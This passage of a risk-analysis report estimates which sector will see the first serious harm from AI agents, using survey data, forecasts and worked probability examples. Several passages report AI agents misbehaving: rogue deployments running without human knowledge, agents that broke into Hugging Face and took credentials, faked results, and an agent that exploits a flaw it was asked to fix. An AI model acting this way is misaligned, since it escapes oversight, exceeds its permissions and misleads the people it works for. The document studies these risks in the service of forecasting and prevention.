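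The skill of the staff is harder to observe. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* suggests that experienced users of Claude Code may have a better sense of when oversight is needed. Technology firms employ many people who can repair a faulty agent instead of withdrawing it, which might explain their low failure rate. Professional-services firms may have such people too. In that sector, 38% of respondents told McKinsey that their organisation had built software with coding agents instead of buying it, close to the 41% in technology, although building software doesn't prove that a firm can maintain it.

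Better monitoring raises the number of reported failures, and Gravitee's survey found that healthcare had the smallest share of unmonitored agents. But IBM found that healthcare organisations took 220 days to identify a breach, compared with 183 overall, which suggests worse monitoring. Both findings could be true if hospitals monitor their few agents closely but the rest of their networks badly. Until someone measures detection directly, we can't tell whether monitoring explains why healthcare reports more failures.

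Shared suppliers can raise a whole sector's rate at once, as Drift showed. More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's study reported a breach of an AI model or application. The most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications and programming interfaces (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (also 27%). Both depend much more on what an organisation has connected and who supplies it than on whether it is a bank or a retailer.

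### A study that could separate the explanations

A useful study would use the same agent for the same job in several sectors. Appointment booking would be a suitable job, because clinics, banks and councils all do it. Every deployer would run the same model version, keep complete logs and record how many actions the agent took. Independent auditors would check a random sample of actions, including ones nobody had complained about, without knowing which rules the agent had worked under.

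Each difference needs its own treatment:

- **Data sensitivity:** give some copies of the agent invented medical notes and others invented restaurant bookings, with otherwise identical tasks. A leak would then hurt nobody.
- **Legacy integration:** connect some copies to the old system and others to a modern copy of the same records.
- **Regulatory pressure:** follow similar firms before and after a rule takes effect. The EU's core high-risk rules will reach some systems eight months later than others, which provides a temporary comparison group. Firms should also list the agents they decided not to launch, so that researchers can measure selection.
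- **Tolerance for autonomy:** assign approval rules at random within each firm. For dangerous actions, the agent should only propose what it would have done.

Planted errors, which Hsu and colleagues proposed for banks, would help to separate *p* from *u*. Another safeguard is Chatrath and colleagues' procedure of choosing a review policy on one set of cases, freezing it and then testing it on different cases. This prevents a policy from looking good only because someone fitted it to past mistakes.

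To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 2% of actions from one of 3%, auditors would need to check about 3,800 actions in each sector if every action were independent. But actions at the same firm tend to have similar outcomes because they share a model, a database and a set of reviewers. If auditors checked 100 actions per firm and the correlation between them were 0.05, they would need about six times as many actions (1 + 99 × 0.05), or roughly 230 firms in each sector. Comparing approval rules within the same firms would take far fewer firms, so researchers could probably measure the effect of autonomy long before they could rank the sectors.

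## Where serious harm is likely to come first

An agent may first do serious harm in a sector other than the one with the most agent failures. Expected harm depends on all four terms of the model, so serious harm can come first in a sector where agents take few bad actions if people seldom stop those actions or if each one is especially dangerous.

### A worked example

The inputs in this table are invented.

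| | Software | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions per year (*A*) | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Chance that an action is bad (*p*) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Chance that nobody stops it in time (*u*) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that it then does serious harm (*s*) | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Bad actions per year | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad actions that nobody stops | 50,000 | 100 |
| **Serious harms per year** | **0.5** | **1** |

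AI agents in software take 500 times as many bad actions that nobody stops as agents in hospitals do. Hospitals still have twice as many serious harms, because one in 100 of these actions causes serious harm there, compared with one in 100,000 in software.

If harms occur independently and at constant rates, a sector's chance of being first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Hospitals account for 1 of the two sectors' combined 1.5 serious harms a year, so the first has a two-in-three chance of happening in a hospital.

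Suppose that overworked clinicians start approving the agents' proposals without checking them, and *u* in hospitals rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Hospitals would then have five serious harms a year, and the chance that the first serious harm happens in a hospital would be 5 ÷ 5.5, or ten in eleven, even though the agents are the same.

The answer is just as sensitive to *s*, which nobody has measured well. If *s* in hospitals were 0.003 instead of 0.01, hospitals in the original example would have 0.3 serious harms a year, and their chance of being first would fall to 38%. If agent use grows equally fast in both sectors, the first harm comes sooner but the odds stay the same. If use in the original example doubled in software but stayed the same in hospitals, the odds would be even.

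The first serious harm an agent causes may also not be the first that people trace to an agent. Suppose that people correctly trace 90% of the serious harms agents cause in software, but only 20% of those in hospitals, where a patient's decline can have many causes. Software would then have 0.45 known harms a year and hospitals 0.2. The first known harm would be in software about 69% of the time, even though the first harm would probably occur in a hospital.

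### Shared models and suppliers

The calculation assumes that harms occur independently, but many deployers use the same models and suppliers. Suppose software's average of 0.5 serious harms a year came entirely from one shared hosting company, which failed once every 20 years and seriously harmed ten customers each time. The average would be unchanged, but with only 0.05 separate events a year, software's chance of being first would fall from 33% to about 5%. A sector that depends on one supplier can therefore be unlikely to come first and still have the largest number of serious harms in a bad year.

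A shared fault can also affect several sectors at once. If software and hospitals used the same model, and a fault in it caused 0.1 harmful events a year that hit both sectors together, that would leave 0.4 events a year in software alone and 0.9 in hospitals alone. The first event would be in hospitals alone 64% of the time, in software alone 29% of the time, and in both 7% of the time, in which case neither sector would be first.

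Small losses from one shared flaw can also add up to a serious harm, as the individual debts did in Robodebt.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail together, but evidence from deployed systems is limited. Nobody knows how common these shared faults are, and no publicly known case on the scale of the Drift breach involves a flaw in a shared model.

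### Misaligned and compromised agents

The danger from a misaligned agent depends on its capabilities, its permissions and how long it works unattended. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes almost 3,000 actions in an eight-hour night. The *International AI Safety Report* lists similar factors for loss of control, meaning cases where people could regain control of an AI system only at extreme cost or not at all. These factors are the importance of the systems an AI works with, the resources it can reach and the actions it is allowed to take. An agent with access to a cloud account might be able to start new copies of itself, while a customer-service chatbot could not.

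Given these conditions, serious harm seems likely to come first at AI developers, which have the most capable agents and sometimes leave them running for days. Utilities have more dangerous equipment, but they mostly keep agents away from it.

What attackers can gain also affects which agents they compromise first. In Gray Swan's contests, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 0.3% of the time. If each attempt cost $10 (an invented figure), an attacker would break even on a target worth about $3,300. Many crypto wallets and company accounts hold more than that. Hijacking a pump controller brings in no money unless the attacker can demand a ransom, so it appeals mainly to extortionists and hostile states. Compromise is therefore more likely to come first where agents control money, or hold data and passwords that criminals can sell or use.

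### Predictions for each group of sectors

Forecasters have mostly answered related questions, such as which sectors are vulnerable to AI in general or what might cause a large disaster, but their answers support four competing predictions about where serious harm is likely to come first.

**AI developers and software firms.** The best evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made such a deployment very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. The message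 board that OpenAI's agents used in July fits this warning fairly well.

Companies could withdraw from the assessment without anyone announcing it, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected some of its decisions.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who once forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, told senators that if companies automate AI research, they will have agent groups hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He sees about a 50% chance that companies will automate it by the end of 2028. Hundreds of thousands of agents would take many more actions (*A*). Staff would also depend on AI-written explanations to follow the work, which would probably raise *u*.

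The main objection is that developers' known incidents have done little damage. According to The Decoder, the 44 incidents that METR has documented include faked results, which are far from serious harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. But a catastrophe is much worse than the serious harms discussed here, so a low risk of catastrophe is little evidence that the risk of serious harm is low.

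**Finance and crypto.** *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to 24 risks, and could revise their ratings over three rounds after reading each other's reasons. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. For finance, they were especially worried about fraud and about AI systems being attacked or failing.

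This supports the prediction only indirectly, because much of the fraud would come from criminals using their own AI. The categories are also broad. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "information" includes film studios and broadcasters as well as telecommunications and data processing, and its high rating partly reflects disinformation. Utilities are in the same category as shops and transport firms. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the results.

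The stronger evidence for this prediction is that crypto agents have already lost money to mistakes and attackers, and that nobody can simply reverse a crypto transfer.

**Health care.** The experts gave health care a median of 4 out of 5 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI, and Saeri and colleagues note that medical failures harm people immediately. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Those were written answers, some probably from outdated models, and a clinician might have caught many of the harmful ones. The best reason to expect serious harm here early is that one seriously injured patient is enough to meet the definition, and agents in Utah already renew prescriptions.

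**Essential services.** This prediction has the most explicit forecasts supporting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) in May and June 2026. It asked them for the probability that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

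| | By 2050 | By 2035 | By 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 62% | about 31% | about 16% |
| Median superforecaster | 70% | about 35% | about 18% |
| Median member of the public | 35% | – | – |

The forecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2035, and apparently a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. The later two columns of the table show these chances multiplied by the 2050 figures, which gives only approximate results because the figures are medians. The causes the forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

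*Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), by the research and advisory firm Gartner, predicts that this will happen by 2028. It gives the example of a model that mistakes ordinary electricity demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. The announcement gives no probability or method, and Gartner sells advice to the security chiefs it is warning. The example involves a predictive model, so a blackout could fulfil the prediction without any language-model agent being at fault.

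Much of the disagreement comes from how large a harm each forecaster has in mind. Suppose hospital agents seriously injure one patient a year, while a utility's agent causes a disaster once in 50 years that injures hundreds. Hospitals then have a 98% chance of causing the first serious injury, but the utility is almost certain to cause the first event with at least 50 victims. The Forecasting Research Institute's results are therefore compatible with health care coming first under the definition used here.

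### What insurers exclude and charge

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so their terms could show which sectors they consider most dangerous. So far, the terms mainly show how uncertain insurers are.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. These policies cover a business when it injures other people or damages their property. A lawyer told Insurance Journal that by July, more insurers were asking US state regulators for permission to use the office's three AI exclusions (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects large losses, or because it has too little data to set a price.

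Cyber insurers have mostly kept covering AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they are mainly clarifying how existing policy wording applies. QBE, for example, treats AI as a "risk amplifier" and still covers conventional cyber incidents that involve it. However, some in the industry are discussing exclusions for cases where one model or platform causes losses at many organisations. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event.

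These policies usually assume a specific security event, such as a break-in, so they are poorly suited to losses caused by misaligned agents. Claims Journal describes a hypothetical company that gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws. The agent instead exploits a flaw and exposes sensitive data. The company has suffered a loss, but no conventional hacker was involved, and perhaps no initial access was unauthorised.

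Insurance prices are not much use for comparing sectors. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives limits of $2 million to $50 million for standalone AI liability policies, and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. The premiums could vary because of the customer's size, the amount of cover or the sector. If a $50 million policy cost $300,000 a year, the premiums would pay for one full claim about every 167 years, before the insurer's expenses. That price would still be a poor guide to the worst disasters, because the insurer would pay $50 million whether the loss was $50 million or $5 billion.

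Insurers' concern about shared platforms is still useful evidence, because insurers would have to pay many customers at once if a platform failed. It supports treating a supplier's failure as a single large event, as in the hosting company example, but it doesn't show which sector will see serious harm first.

### Data, money, injury and disruption

Each kind of serious harm has a different most likely source. The table gives judgements based on the cases and forecasts, not measured probabilities.

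| Harm | Has it already happened? | Most likely place for the first or next case | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large loss of data | Arguably, in the Drift breach | A supplier whose agent connects to many companies | Compromised agent |
| Very large loss of money | No known case | A crypto exchange or trading firm | Compromised agent |
| Death or serious injury | No confirmed case | Health care | Task failure |
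| Lasting disruption of an essential service | No known case | A software or cloud supplier that the service depends on | Unsanctioned action or compromised agent |

**Data.** The Drift breach is the strongest candidate for the first serious harm. It involved a compromised agent, and the definition doesn't require the AI to have made a mistake. The main objection is that much of the stolen data was business contact details, and nobody has shown that the resulting harm was on the same scale as the theft. Someone who counts only losses with proven severe consequences would say that no public case qualifies yet.

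Misaligned agents have not caused a comparable loss. The next attempt will most likely come from an AI developer, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already obtained production credentials and private code.

Saeri and colleagues' severity scale is a rough benchmark for financial losses. It classes losses of $1 million to $100 million as "substantial" and larger ones as "severe". The biggest known loss by a crypto agent, Lobstar Wilde's gift, was worth about $450,000 on paper and far less in practice, which puts it below the scale's first level.

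The people with the most reckless agents may not have enough money for a very large loss, since an agent with a $50,000 wallet can't lose $100 million of its owner's money. The first very large loss therefore requires an agent that controls a lot of money, can transfer it quickly and has weak limits. A crypto exchange or trading firm could combine all three, while banks usually keep agents from releasing payments. Attackers are the most likely cause because they would look for this combination. A bank could have the first such loss if it let agents release payments before it had tested the limits.

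Agents are clearly most likely to cause injuries first in health care, where they can directly affect a patient's treatment. The cause will probably be an ordinary mistake, such as renewing a drug that a specialist has stopped, rather than misalignment or an attack. The *International AI Safety Report* already lists medical misdiagnoses among the documented harms of general-purpose AI, but it doesn't show that an agent took the harmful action. An agent may already have injured someone without anyone recognising the cause.

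Health care is a less certain choice for where serious harm will come first if a misaligned or compromised agent causes it, because the agent might belong to a hospital's software supplier rather than to the hospital itself.

**Disruption.** The first lasting disruption caused by an agent is more likely to start at a software supplier than at an infrastructure operator such as a utility. Forecasters worry most about critical infrastructure, and they are probably right that the largest disasters could occur there, but agents at utilities mostly do office work. Agents at software companies can already delete databases and change live systems. The *International AI Safety Report* counts cloud platforms as critical infrastructure alongside energy grids and financial systems. An agent could disrupt an emergency service, for example, by destroying the database behind a city's ambulance dispatch.

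Apart from harms involving data, the next serious harm will probably be an injury in health care, because injuring a single patient is enough. The next one people recognise is more likely to be a large theft from a crypto firm, because the owner would notice the missing money.

### Evidence that would change the prediction

A long period without known harm is evidence that a sector is less risky only if people would have recognised the harm. If serious harms happen once a year on average and people recognise all of them, the chance of two years without a known harm is about 14%, so two such years would be a good reason to lower the estimated rate. If people trace only one in five of these harms to an agent, that chance is 67%, and two years without a known harm are very weak evidence. Better investigation of patient injuries would therefore do more than waiting to establish how likely serious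 harm is in health care.

Several other observations would change the ranking:

- **Reviewers miss most planted errors in hospitals.** This would raise *u* and strengthen the case for health care. Good results from Utah's prescription pilot after physicians stop checking renewals in advance would weaken it.
- **Banks let agents release large payments without approval.** Banks would then rival crypto firms as the likely place for a very large financial loss, especially if attackers had already hijacked a smaller payment agent.
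- **Utilities or their suppliers give agents direct control of equipment.** *A* would no longer be close to zero for the most dangerous actions, and an essential service could become the likeliest place for a first disruption.
- **METR finds that rogue deployments have become hard to shut down.** METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of AI companies in late 2026. Such a finding would strengthen the case for AI developers. A finding that the companies now stop such groups quickly would weaken it.
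- **Insurers publish claims or prices by sector.** Higher prices for similar cover would be some of the first evidence from people who lose money when they are wrong.

Tests of agents' capabilities may become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A developer might then learn what its agents can do only after they have done it. Records of what agents are permitted to do, how long they run unattended and their near misses would therefore become more important for predicting where harm will come first.
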